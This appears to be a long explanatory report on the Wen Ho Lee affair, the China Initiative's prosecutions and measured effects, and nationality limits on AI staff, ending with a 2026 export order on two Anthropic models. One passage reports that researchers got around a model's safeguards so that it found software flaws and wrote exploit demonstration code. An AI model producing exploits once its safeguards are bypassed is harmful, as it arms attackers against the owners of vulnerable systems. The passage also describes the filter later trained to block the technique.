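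Suspecting Lee did not make the secrets safer. The *Executive Summary* of the Attorney General's Review Team says the FBI at first wanted Lee to keep his access to secret files so that he would not realise he was under investigation. In August 1997 the FBI's director told the Energy Department not to keep Lee's access open for the FBI's sake, but the department left it in place for another 16 months. In 1997 Lee downloaded some of the most sensitive files. The FBI could have searched his work computer years earlier but did not.

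In December 1998 contractors gave Lee a polygraph test and said he had passed, but the FBI studied the same charts and decided that he had not. Agents made threatening references to electrocution when they questioned him in March 1999, and the laboratory fired him the next day.

### The charges and the apology

After Lee agreed to a search of his office, investigators found a serious security violation unrelated to the W-88. Between 1993 and 1997, he had copied more than 800 megabytes of weapons data, equivalent to over 400,000 pages, to an unsecured computer network and then to portable tapes. Investigators never found seven of the tapes, which Lee later said he had thrown away.

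In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with 59 crimes, none of them espionage. The Congressional Record (2000) gives the breakdown:

| Charge | Counts |
|---|---|
| Mishandling restricted nuclear data, intending to injure the United States and to help a foreign country | 39 |
| Unlawfully obtaining defence information | 10 |
| Unlawfully keeping defence information | 10 |

Each of the 39 nuclear data charges carried a possible life sentence. At a bail hearing, a senior Los Alamos scientist testified that the files could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands. Judge James Parker refused bail. Lee was kept in solitary confinement throughout his time in jail, at first with a break of only one hour a week, when he could see his family. Guards shackled him when he left his cell.

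On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping defence information, and the government dropped the others. Judge Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), Parker tells Lee that the executive branch had misled the court, and he apologises for the "unfair manner" of Lee's detention. Attorney General Janet Reno replied that she regretted the judge's view but had followed the evidence and the law, according to a U.S. Department of Justice transcript.

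Parker called the offence serious and the 278 days in jail "not unjust", but he objected to the jail conditions and to what the government had told him. He noted that the plea bargain spared the government from handing over documents he had ordered it to produce, some of which might have explained why it had treated Lee so harshly. The Senate subcommittee called Lee's downloads a serious threat to national security, but asked whether officials had used harsh treatment to force a confession.

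In his memoir, *My Country Versus Me*, Lee complains that officials leaked accusations that he was a spy to the press but never charged him with spying. He sued the government over the leaks and in 2006 received $1.645 million, $895,000 from the government and the rest from five news organisations. The government did not admit wrongdoing.

### Whether it was ethnic profiling

The strongest written evidence of profiling is the Energy Department's June 1995 investigative plan. It proposed starting with US citizens "of Chinese heritage" who had worked on the warhead, because American intelligence believed China preferred to recruit ethnic Chinese as spies.

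Bellows found that investigators had never carried out this part of the plan. Instead, they had collected records of people who had access to W-88 information, had travelled to China or had hosted Chinese visitors. Of the 20 Livermore employees named in the final report, nine were born in the United States and eight in mainland China, Taiwan or Hong Kong, one of them to American diplomats. Bellows concluded that the inquiry had many problems but that racism was not one of them, and the Senate subcommittee also called the charge of profiling unfounded.

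Robert Vrooman, former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, swore that racial profiling was "a crucial component" in identifying Lee. Charles Washington, a former acting head of counterintelligence at the Energy Department, also said Lee's race played a part. The World Socialist Web Site (2001) notes that both men gave their sworn statements after Bellows had finished, although Bellows knew of Vrooman's earlier comments to the press.

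Notra Trulock, the department's former intelligence chief, told senators that both men were lying. He said he had stopped managers from building a database of the ethnicity of Americans with access to nuclear secrets, according to CBS News' *Lee Probe Focused On Bias, Risk*. He had also said that nine of the 12 people considered were white, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ex-Official Denies Bias in Los Alamos Spy Case* (1999). Both Vrooman and Trulock had reputations to protect, since Vrooman had been responsible for counterintelligence at Los Alamos and Trulock had pressed the case.

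Bellows mainly looked for deliberate targeting and found none, but that does not rule out a subtler bias. Thomas Joo, a law professor quoted in UC Davis' *Racial Bias Singled out Lee as Suspect, Professor Says*, argued that investigators may have been biased without knowing it. They also checked travel to China and contact with Chinese visitors, which are reasonable criteria in a spy case. But people who have relatives in China or speak Chinese are more likely to travel there and host Chinese visitors, so these criteria could have brought Chinese Americans to the top of the list even if nobody looked at ancestry.

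### Recruitment at the laboratories

Democracy Now! reported that two academic associations had called on Asian American scientists not to work at the national laboratories. In July 2000 The New York Times reported that Asian Americans were avoiding the laboratories. Lee's case was probably not the only reason, because technology companies were offering high salaries at the time and the laboratories had started giving polygraph tests to more staff.

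Official findings about the treatment of Asian American staff conflicted. An Energy Department task force collected many complaints of bias in 2000. A year later, the department's inspector general found no bias in the information he reviewed (Glanz, 2001, *Investigation Finds No Bias Against Asians in U.S. Labs*). A scientist deciding whether to apply to the labs would probably have paid more attention to colleagues' complaints than to the inspector general's finding.

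Security at Los Alamos remained poor while Lee was in jail. In 2000 two hard drives containing nuclear secrets went missing there and later turned up behind a photocopier. The disappearance prompted the official review *Science and Security*.

### Real spies

The people in this table passed secrets from defence or intelligence work. They are well-known examples, so the table does not show what share of spies come from any group.

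| Person | Family origin | Secrets passed | Key evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | German | Atomic bomb design, to the Soviet Union | Decoded Soviet messages, then his confession | 14-year sentence, 1950 |
| Larry Wu-tai Chin | Chinese | CIA documents, to China for about 30 years | A Chinese defector, then his own admissions | Convicted in 1986, killed himself before sentencing |
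| Peter Lee | Chinese | Nuclear weapons research, to Chinese scientists | His own admissions | One year in a halfway house, 1998 |
| Chi Mak | Chinese | Data on quiet submarine engines, for China | Surveillance, notes in his rubbish, an encrypted disc | Over 24 years in prison, 2008 |
| Noshir Gowadia | Indian | Design for a stealthy missile exhaust, to China | Searches of his home, then his own admissions | 32 years in prison, 2011 |

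Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked at Los Alamos during the war and gave bomb secrets to the Soviet Union out of Communist conviction. Theodore Hall, a New York-born physicist at Los Alamos, also spied for the Soviets out of Communist conviction.

Chin and Chi Mak are the best evidence for the view that China recruits people of Chinese descent. Peter Lee's case is less clear. He disclosed secrets during a visit to China in 1985, reportedly to help its scientists and improve his reputation there. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage, partly because the government had since declassified the laser research he had discussed. China also buys secrets from people with no family ties to it, such as Gowadia, who had worked on the B-2 bomber.

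### Scientists who moved to China

Scientists can take valuable knowledge abroad without breaking the law. A 2017 newspaper article described a "Los Alamos Club" of former laboratory scientists doing military research in China. The article prompted Strider (2022), the company that sells intelligence on state-backed theft, to find out who they were. Strider's *The Los Alamos Club* (2023) counts 162 scientists who had contributed to research at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Only 15 had been permanent staff, and at least one of those had held a clearance for nuclear secrets.

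The best-known member, Chen Shiyi, is a turbulence expert who became president of a university in Shenzhen and recruited other scientists with links to Los Alamos, according to ThePrint. Strider says members of the group have helped China develop hypersonic weapons, jet engines and quieter submarines.

Strider's chief executive told Federal News Network that the company had used open sources. Such sources can show where people work and what they publish, but rarely whether they took secrets. It is legal to change jobs and to use general skills learned in a previous one. The 162 departures average fewer than five a year, and they mean little unless we know how many Chinese researchers stayed in the United States. In October 2022, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2022) cited Strider's findings in a letter saying that the Chinese Communist Party had "infiltrated" American laboratories.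 That word suggests that China sent these scientists to the laboratories, but Strider documented their move back to China.

China may still benefit militarily. If so, the United States could limit which visiting researchers work on sensitive subjects, or make staying more attractive. Hunting for spies would not stop people from leaving legally, and Qian's case suggests it could encourage them to go.

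### How suspicion forms

In Lee's case, officials saw China make progress and found a document that seemed to explain it. They then listed people at two laboratories who had access to the design or contacts with China, but mistakenly ruled out one of the laboratories and soon settled on Lee. After that, they tended to read ambiguous evidence as a sign of guilt. For example, Bellows's review lists Sylvia Lee's hosting of Chinese delegations among the reasons for suspicion, although she had given the FBI information about such visitors for years.

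Ancestry can be relevant evidence and still point to the wrong person. Suppose the source of the W-88 leak was one of 300 people, 30 of them of Chinese descent, and there was an 80% chance that it was one of those 30. Each of the 30 would then have a 2.7% chance of being the source, compared with 0.07% for each of the others. Investigators could reasonably look at the 30 early on, but any one of them would almost certainly be innocent, and there would be a one-in-five chance that the source was someone outside the group.

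The 80% figure is also hard to check. If investigators mostly watch Chinese Americans, most of the spies they catch will be Chinese Americans, which will make the focus seem justified. The Justice Department's prosecutions of academics after 2018 raised the same problem.

### Comparison with AI companies

A Chinese AI company's sudden success can arouse the same suspicion of spying as China's warhead tests did in 1992. But it is even weaker evidence than the tests were, because China now has so many AI researchers of its own. For the same reason, one returning engineer would probably matter less to China now than Qian did in 1955, when China had hardly any rocket specialists.

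AI companies usually have better evidence of who copied what than the Energy Department had in 1995. Google identified Linwei Ding's uploads from his network history, without having to guess from his background. Such records are much less useful when someone leaks a training method from memory. A company investigating that kind of leak would be in much the same position as the department was, and would face the same temptation to start by looking at employees' ancestry.

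The weapons laboratories gave secret nuclear work almost entirely to citizens with security clearances, and kept records of these employees' foreign travel and contacts. AI companies employ many foreigners and know much less about their staff. However, excluding foreigners would not have prevented the Lee affair. Lee was an American citizen born in Taiwan, so current proposals to bar Chinese citizens from the national laboratories would not have affected him.

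Lee also had a judge, defence lawyers and several official reviews to expose the government's mistakes. A private company can usually dismiss an engineer it suspects without showing its evidence to anyone, so a similar mistake there might never be discovered.

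## The China Initiative and its measured effects

From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme meant to stop China from stealing American secrets. Prosecutors won some solid convictions for trade secret theft, but many of the best-known defendants were professors accused of leaving Chinese jobs or grants off official forms, and several of those cases collapsed. Researchers have since found widespread fear among Chinese-born scientists and a fall in the influence of research by Americans who had worked with colleagues in China. It is harder to establish how much of this the programme caused.

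### From trade secrets to disclosure forms

The programme's targets included trade secret theft, hacking, economic espionage and covert Chinese influence. From the start they also included "non-traditional collectors", the department's term for researchers and others whom China might use to obtain technology.

To justify the focus on China, the Department of Justice (2020) said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60% of trade secret cases had some link to China. Prosecutors rarely charge economic espionage, so the 80% figure covers a small number of cases. Both figures depend on where investigators looked. The department's web page still gave the same two percentages in November 2021, three years into the programme.

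Much of the suspicion of universities came from Chinese talent programmes, which offer scientists money and laboratories to work in China. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, calls economic espionage a significant aspect of the best-known programme, the Thousand Talents Program of 2008. But American professors could generally join legally, and most university research is published anyway, so investigators seldom found stolen secrets. They could much more easily find incomplete grant applications. Deceiving the government to get a grant is a crime, but prosecutors must show that the applicant did so knowingly and that the missing information mattered.

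Agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of hiding connections with Chinese institutions when he applied for research money, according to AAJA Voices' *It won’t take long until it’s my turn*. The case failed partly because Energy Department officials later indicated that the application had not required him to list them. A year after the arrest, prosecutors dropped the case and admitted that they could no longer meet their burden of proof, as the law firm Dechert recounts in *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* (2022). By then his laboratory had closed and his research group had broken up.

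Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to go on trial under the programme. NASA may not fund joint work with China or Chinese companies, and prosecutors said Hu had defrauded the agency by concealing a part-time post at a Beijing university. An FBI agent admitted at the trial to giving the University of Tennessee false information about Hu. The jury could not reach a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu, partly because there was no evidence that he had meant to cheat NASA, which got the research it paid for.

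In a commentary published by the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, Gorski and Toomey (2021) describe Hu's case as an employment or administrative matter that the government turned into a crime. They also show that such mistakes began before 2018. In 2015 prosecutors accused the physicist Xiaoxing Xi of sharing a sensitive device called a pocket heater with China, then dropped the charges because they had misunderstood the technology.

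### MIT Technology Review's database

The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so outsiders had to work out which prosecutions counted. In December 2021, Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review published the fullest attempt. As they explained in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021), they started from the department's press releases and found the matching court documents, which sometimes differed from the releases. They then added cases that officials had acknowledged but not listed, including Chen's.

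| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Cases | 77 |
| Defendants | More than 150 |
| Cases with a charge under the Economic Espionage Act | 19, or 25% |
| Cases about research integrity, mostly undisclosed ties | 23, or 30% |
| Individual defendants of Chinese heritage | Nearly 90% |
| Defendants convicted by then | About a quarter |

The Economic Espionage Act also covers ordinary trade secret theft, so fewer than 19 cases alleged an intent to help a foreign government. The programme quickly shifted towards cases about paperwork. None of its 2018 cases concerned research integrity, but about half of the new ones in 2020 did.

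The conviction figure makes the programme look worse than it was. Many cases were still pending, and some defendants, such as alleged hackers in China, will probably never stand trial. The figure for Chinese heritage is hard to interpret without a comparison, since prosecutors looking for links to China will mostly find people who have them. A better test would be whether prosecutors treated professors who hid jobs in Beijing more harshly than those who hid jobs in Zurich, but the database can't be used for this because it covers only China cases.

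Two days after the reporters sent the department questions, it removed 17 cases and 39 defendants from its web page. The reporters kept the deleted cases in their database. Anyone relying on the shortened official list would have got a misleading picture of the programme.

The department gave its fullest reply when it ended the programme. In a speech on 23 February 2022, Matthew Olsen, then head of the National Security Division, said that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions (Olsen 2022, *Countering Nation-State Threats*). But he accepted that grouping cases under the China Initiative name had helped create a perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also said that prosecutions over research grants could frighten scientists.

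Olsen replaced the programme with a strategy covering all hostile states. His division would supervise academic cases and consider whether the evidence showed intent, whether the omission mattered and whether the case had any connection to national or economic security. Scientists who corrected their own forms would be less likely to face charges. Olsen described the review as forward-looking, so it did not settle whether the earlier prosecutions had been fair, though Hu's case would have been weak under the new criteria.

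### Charges and sentences by ethnicity

Andrew Kim, a lawyer and visiting scholar at the South Texas College of Law, used court records to study 276 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1996 and 2020. He inferred their ethnicity mainly from their names. The Committee of 100 published the study in 2021.

Kim found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged but significantly less likely to be convicted, according to MIT Technology Review. By his count, as many as one in three Asian Americans accused under the act may have been innocent of spying. Those convicted received sentences about twice as long as defendants with Western names.

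Just under half of Kim's defendants were accused of stealing secrets that would benefit China. The magazine contrasted this with the much higher figures US officials had used, but those figures measure different things. The officials' 80% figure covers only economic espionage cases, while Kim also counted trade secret theft, which is charged far more often. Their 60% figure covers trade secret theft, but it includes cases with any link to China, even if nobody there stood to benefit.

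The lower conviction rate is Kim's best evidence of bias, because more cases against a group should fail if prosecutors accept weaker evidence against it. But more can also fail when prosecutors apply the same standard to everyone. For example, prosecutors might charge anyone they think a jury is at least 70% likely to convict. If most cases against one group have a 95% chance of success and most against another have a 75% chance, the second group will be acquitted more often. Cases involving China could well be harder to prove, because witnesses and records are often in China. Dropped charges also do not always mean that the defendant was innocent.

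The sentencing gap could also reflect federal guidelines, which recommend longer sentences for people who intended to send a trade secret abroad, and longer still if they meant to help a foreign government. Neither increase applies to someone who takes a secret to a domestic competitor. A fair comparison would match defendants by the value of what they stole and where it was going, but with 276 defendants over 24 years, there would be few close matches.

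### Fear and departures

In 2023 the sociologist Yu Xie and four co-authors published a study of Chinese-born scientists in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. An earlier version, *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), describes a survey, conducted from December 2021 to March 2022, of 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities.

| Response | Share |
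|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wanted to avoid applying for federal grants (past recipients only) | 45% |
| Feared conducting research | 42% |
| Wanted to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |

These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin scientists as a whole. The researchers ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest, and had no list of scientists from which to draw a random sample. Frightened scientists had more reason to reply. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the likely biases exaggerate the programme's harm, but point out that two similar surveys gave consistent results. Those surveys offer only modest reassurance if they attracted the same kind of respondent.

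The survey is more informative about what people feared. Of those who felt unsafe, 67% cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65% cited anti-Asian hatred and violence, which had become more common during the pandemic. The programme could have caused the first fear but hardly all of the second. Among the 445 who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, as one would expect after the Chen and Hu cases.

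The researchers measured departures by tracking changes in the institutions that scientists listed on their papers. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, according to AsAmNews' *Chinese scientists leaving the U.S. as many feel unwelcomed* (2023). The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions reports that departures increased by 75% after the China Initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China.

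Departures were already rising before 2018, however. If the 75% compares 2018 with 2021, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018, and the number had been growing by 6.6% a year since 2010. At that rate, about 1,800 would have left in 2021 anyway. By this estimate, the programme could explain at most the other 800 or so departures, and several other causes may have contributed to those.

Recruitment may also have contributed to the departures. China was offering returning scientists money, prestige and capable assistants, and its universities were improving. American visa restrictions and racial hostility were pushing people out too, and 83% of the survey's respondents had been insulted outside work in the previous year. But China's closed borders made returning harder during the pandemic, so departures might otherwise have risen further. The timing of departures is also imprecise, because a new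 address may not appear on a paper until a year or more after a scientist moves.

The data are good evidence that more scientists left, but they do not show how many left because of the China Initiative. The vast majority stayed. Although 61% of respondents had thought about leaving, having thought about it is a poor guide to who will go.

### The effect on research

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ran its own investigations alongside the Justice Department's. In August 2018 its director wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases concerned China. Some scientists lost their grants or jobs, but few faced criminal investigation. *Pandora's Box* quotes a later NIH director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledging that government actions had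 unintentionally created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian researchers.

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared the research output of two groups of American life scientists: 35,140 who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. They checked whether the gap between the groups changed after 2018. This method removes the effects of fixed differences between individuals and of anything that affected everyone equally in a given year. They also adjusted for earlier productivity and Asian heritage.

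Scientists with Chinese collaborators published 2.1% fewer papers in the main medical database than they otherwise would have, and citations to their papers there fell by 10.1%. The loss in quantity is small, roughly one paper per scientist every eight years, because these scientists had averaged about six such papers a year. Losses were larger among Asian scientists and in fields that relied heavily on NIH money and Chinese partners.

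The pandemic is the most obvious rival explanation, because China's long lockdowns could have hurt scientists with Chinese collaborators more than those with French ones. Jia and colleagues reply that the decline began in 2019 and was largest where NIH funding mattered most. The second point is stronger, because most papers published in 2019 reported work begun before the NIH's letter, which makes such a quick effect a little surprising. Chinese scientists may also have cited their former collaborators less, which could explain some of the fall in citations even if the research was as good as before.

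Even if all 214 investigated scientists belonged to the group with Chinese partners, they would make up only 0.6% of it. The study therefore mostly measures how scientists who were not investigated reacted. In interviews with 12 scientists, several said they had become reluctant to start projects with colleagues in China. They were responding to the NIH, the Justice Department and worsening relations between the two countries, and the study cannot separate their effects. The study is still better evidence of harm than the survey, because it records what scientists did and includes a comparison group.

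### Convictions that held

Defenders of the programme can point to convictions that survived, including several for economic espionage.

| Defendant | Employer | Conviction | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon You | Coca-Cola, then Eastman Chemical | Economic espionage and theft of secrets about can coatings | 14 years, though an appeal court ordered a new sentencing |
| Xiang Haitao | A Monsanto subsidiary | Conspiracy to commit economic espionage, over farming software | 29 months |
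| Xiaoqing Zheng | General Electric | Conspiracy to commit economic espionage, over turbine technology | 2 years |
| Song Guo Zheng | Ohio State University | False statements about Chinese ties while using NIH grants | 37 months |
| Charles Lieber | Harvard University | False statements and tax offences over payments from a Chinese university | Two days already served, six months' home confinement |

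Some disclosure cases were sound, including those against Song Guo Zheng and Lieber. Lieber, a white American chemist, had hidden a Chinese bank account and a Thousand Talents contract worth up to $50,000 a month. Opponents of closing the programme cited his conviction, as in The Michigan Star's *DOJ Kills the China Initiative*. But neither man was convicted of stealing anything. The three espionage cases all arose at companies, which had valuable secrets to steal.

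Prosecutors may not have needed the programme to win these cases. The intelligence officer Yanjun Xu was arrested seven months before it began, and prosecutors first charged Linwei Ding two years after it ended. The programme may also have deterred theft or persuaded professors to be more honest about their Chinese income, but none of these studies measured either effect.

### Attempts to bring it back

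Republicans in Congress have tried repeatedly to revive the programme. The House passed a bill to do so in September 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. A year later the House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-272* called ending the programme "deeply irresponsible" and told the National Security Division to set up an office to counter Chinese espionage against businesses and universities. It repeated the department's old 80% and 60% figures as evidence. The spending bill it accompanied would have cut the division's budget by $10.8 million, or about 8%.

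The committee had approved the package by 34 votes to 28, but Congress removed the instruction in January 2026 after civil rights groups objected, according to Samson's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (2026). The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026) credits more than 1,000 academics and other supporters with helping to defeat the instruction. The committee's summary of its bill for the following year, the *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, promises to protect research from China but does not mention the programme.

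Some lawyers say the China Initiative has returned without the name. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers linked to China (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Some of his clients had their homes searched or were stopped at the border, but most of the investigations had not led to charges. Fisher knows of cases that are not public, but his caseload could grow faster than the number of investigations, because he defended Gang Chen and worried researchers therefore have good reason to call him.

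In *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026), Clay Zhu, a California lawyer, said that the authorities were moving from criminal prosecution to civil enforcement, which attracts less attention. Criminal charges have continued, however. Youhuang Xiang, a researcher at Indiana University, spent four months in detention, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to smuggling E. coli material rather than to leaving a form incomplete, and was deported to China.

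If Zhu is right, the new campaign will be harder to study than the old one, because border searches and visa cancellations usually leave no records that outsiders can read. Guo, Aloe and Hao were able to check the department's claims about the old campaign because criminal charges leave court records.

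## Nationality limits, clearances and vetting for AI staff

The US government can keep foreign citizens away from sensitive technology in several ways, but private employers have much less freedom to turn people away because of where they come from. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign citizens, including those who worked at Anthropic, from accessing the company's two newest models, then withdrew the order after 18 days. The order revived an argument about whether to exclude Chinese citizens from sensitive AI work, vet people according to what they can access, or put the same limits on everyone.

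### What the law allows

Under US law, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. This is called a deemed export, and the company may need a government licence first. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have worked under this rule for decades, as Khawam and Schnabel explain in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Each application covers one person, and the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decide. Citizens of some partner countries can see certain technology without a licence, but Chinese citizens have no comparable exception. Under the separate rules for weapons technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens.

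Most work at an AI company involves nothing on the control lists, but a model can produce controlled information on request. For example, an employee who tests whether an unreleased model could help build a chemical weapon may receive an answer that the company could not legally show to a foreign colleague.

The Commerce Department can also tell an individual company by private letter that a particular export needs a licence. These "is-informed" letters usually concern sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers and often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

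Security clearances are of little use to most AI companies. A clearance lets someone see classified information, and only the government can grant one, almost always to a US citizen. A company cannot ask for clearances just because its own research is valuable. A clearance also doesn't guarantee loyalty. Larry Wu-tai Chin, for example, spied for China while working for the CIA.

Employment law limits the nationality restrictions a company can impose on its own initiative. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin, meaning the country that a person or the person's ancestors came from. An AI company therefore may not reject an American engineer because she was born in Shanghai. The Supreme Court decided in 1973 that Title VII allows an employer to require US citizenship, unless the requirement is a way of discriminating by national origin. The Immigration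 and Nationality Act, however, forbids most employers to prefer citizens over refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. That protection does not cover people on temporary work visas, who include many foreign AI researchers.

Both laws have national-security exceptions, but a company's own fear of spies does not trigger them. Title VII lets an employer reject someone who has not met a security requirement that a statute or presidential order sets for the job. The immigration law permits a citizenship requirement when a law, regulation, presidential order or government contract requires one. Employers who restrict hiring more than the export rules require can be sued. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it refused to hire refugees and people with asylum, whom the export rules treat like citizens. SpaceX denied wrongdoing, and the department dropped the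 case in 2025.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos went to a small group of trusted organisations for defending their computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

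On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign citizen, anywhere, could use two of the company's models, including Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood the concern to be about bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

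The legal basis was unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter relied on the department's powers over emerging technologies essential to national security and over exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

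The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks said that the administration had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a commercial reason to call the flaw minor, as it did, but it also reported a test that others could repeat. It found that every model it tried, including China's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, the order did not keep this capability from foreign hackers, who could already download a model that had it.

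Anthropic staff struggled to find out why they had lost access. NDTV, relaying a New York Times report, says managers' explanations changed several times. Some employees first heard that the problem was foreign companies getting the models, and others later heard about a security flaw. One asked colleagues, "Does anyone know what to believe?" A rumour spread that the order had locked out Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's best-known researchers. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* explains that the ban did not apply to him because he has a green card.

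Other companies worried, with some reason, that they would be next. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that leadership in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. Khawam and Schnabel, citing The Information, report that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea from a presidential order after the industry objected.

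In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the restriction on Mythos. The letter did not mention Fable. Four days later he withdrew the whole order, writing that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, "including deemed export" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about misuse. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

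A nationality rule was a poor match for the stated concern. An American criminal could have used the Amazon technique as easily as a foreign one, and Anthropic's foreign engineers did not need it to get around safeguards they had helped build. The fix was also technical and had nothing to do with anyone's citizenship. The order makes more sense if officials mainly wanted a quick way to take the models offline, because export law gave them immediate power over foreigners but no comparably quick power over a product's safety.

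The order also showed that a rule about foreigners can affect everyone, because an online service that cannot tell foreign users from Americans has to block both. A ban on Chinese citizens alone would have caused the same problem, since Anthropic would still have had to learn every user's nationality. A company can check its own employees' immigration status much more easily, so the shutdown is weaker evidence against rules that cover only staff.

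### Help with vetting, or a ban

A week before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed a memorandum that took a very different approach. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The help might include sharing intelligence about threats, testing defences and "assisting with personnel vetting". The partnerships are voluntary, and the memorandum does not say whom to vet or how, or mention employees' nationality.

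In January 2026 eleven Republican senators asked the Energy Department to bar Chinese citizens from every site of its 17 national laboratories and from the laboratories' information and technology. The laboratories are taking part in a government AI programme called the Genesis Mission. The senators' letter, published in Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), says the department approved access for about 3,200 Chinese citizens in the 2024 fiscal year, not counting green-card holders.

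The senators argued that vetting would not be enough because the department had too few counterintelligence staff to check so many people, China hid people's links to the Communist Party, and the Chinese state could compel scientists who did not work for it. The first reason supports hiring more staff or admitting fewer visitors from any country. The second is more serious, because a check that relies on records in China will miss whatever the Chinese government conceals.

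But the letter also describes the laboratories' Chinese scientists as people who "will turn everything they know over to the CCP". The senators offered no evidence that many had done so. A follow-up in June, Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), gives newer counts for the 2025 fiscal year: about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs. These figures count opportunities for theft, but the senators present them as "infiltrating". The letter also says Chinese law obliges every citizen abroad to help the intelligence services on demand, but omits the law's condition that they do so "in accordance with law".

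Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the laboratories in the first Trump administration, gave the Senate better reasons for concern. He testified that department policy had once let researchers work for China and an American laboratory at the same time, and that Chinese employees had stolen inventions, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025). He wanted to extend the three weapons laboratories' ban on citizens of hostile countries to all 17 laboratories. Yet the remedies he had introduced himself mostly addressed conduct and technology, such as forbidding staff to join Chinese talent programmes and restricting foreign cooperation in the most sensitive fields.

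Earlier in the same hearing, Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, said that the Energy Department would not exist without the work of Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe on the Manhattan Project. Fermi came from Italy and Bethe from Germany, both wartime enemies of the United States. Their example shows that a strict ban can exclude valuable scientists, though Klaus Fuchs, another German-born scientist on the project, was a spy.

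The proposals in Congress are less absolute than the January letter. The GATE Act, described in Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Colleagues* (2025), would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the national laboratories unless the department and intelligence agencies granted a waiver. By June 2026 Democrats were blocking it in committee. Another draft would admit Russian and Chinese citizens only in exceptional cases, with the energy secretary's approval and 30 days' notice, according to details from the Washington Free Beacon relayed that August in a Russian news report, *США могут запретить гражданам РФ и КНР доступ к нацлабораториям* (Захарова, 2026).

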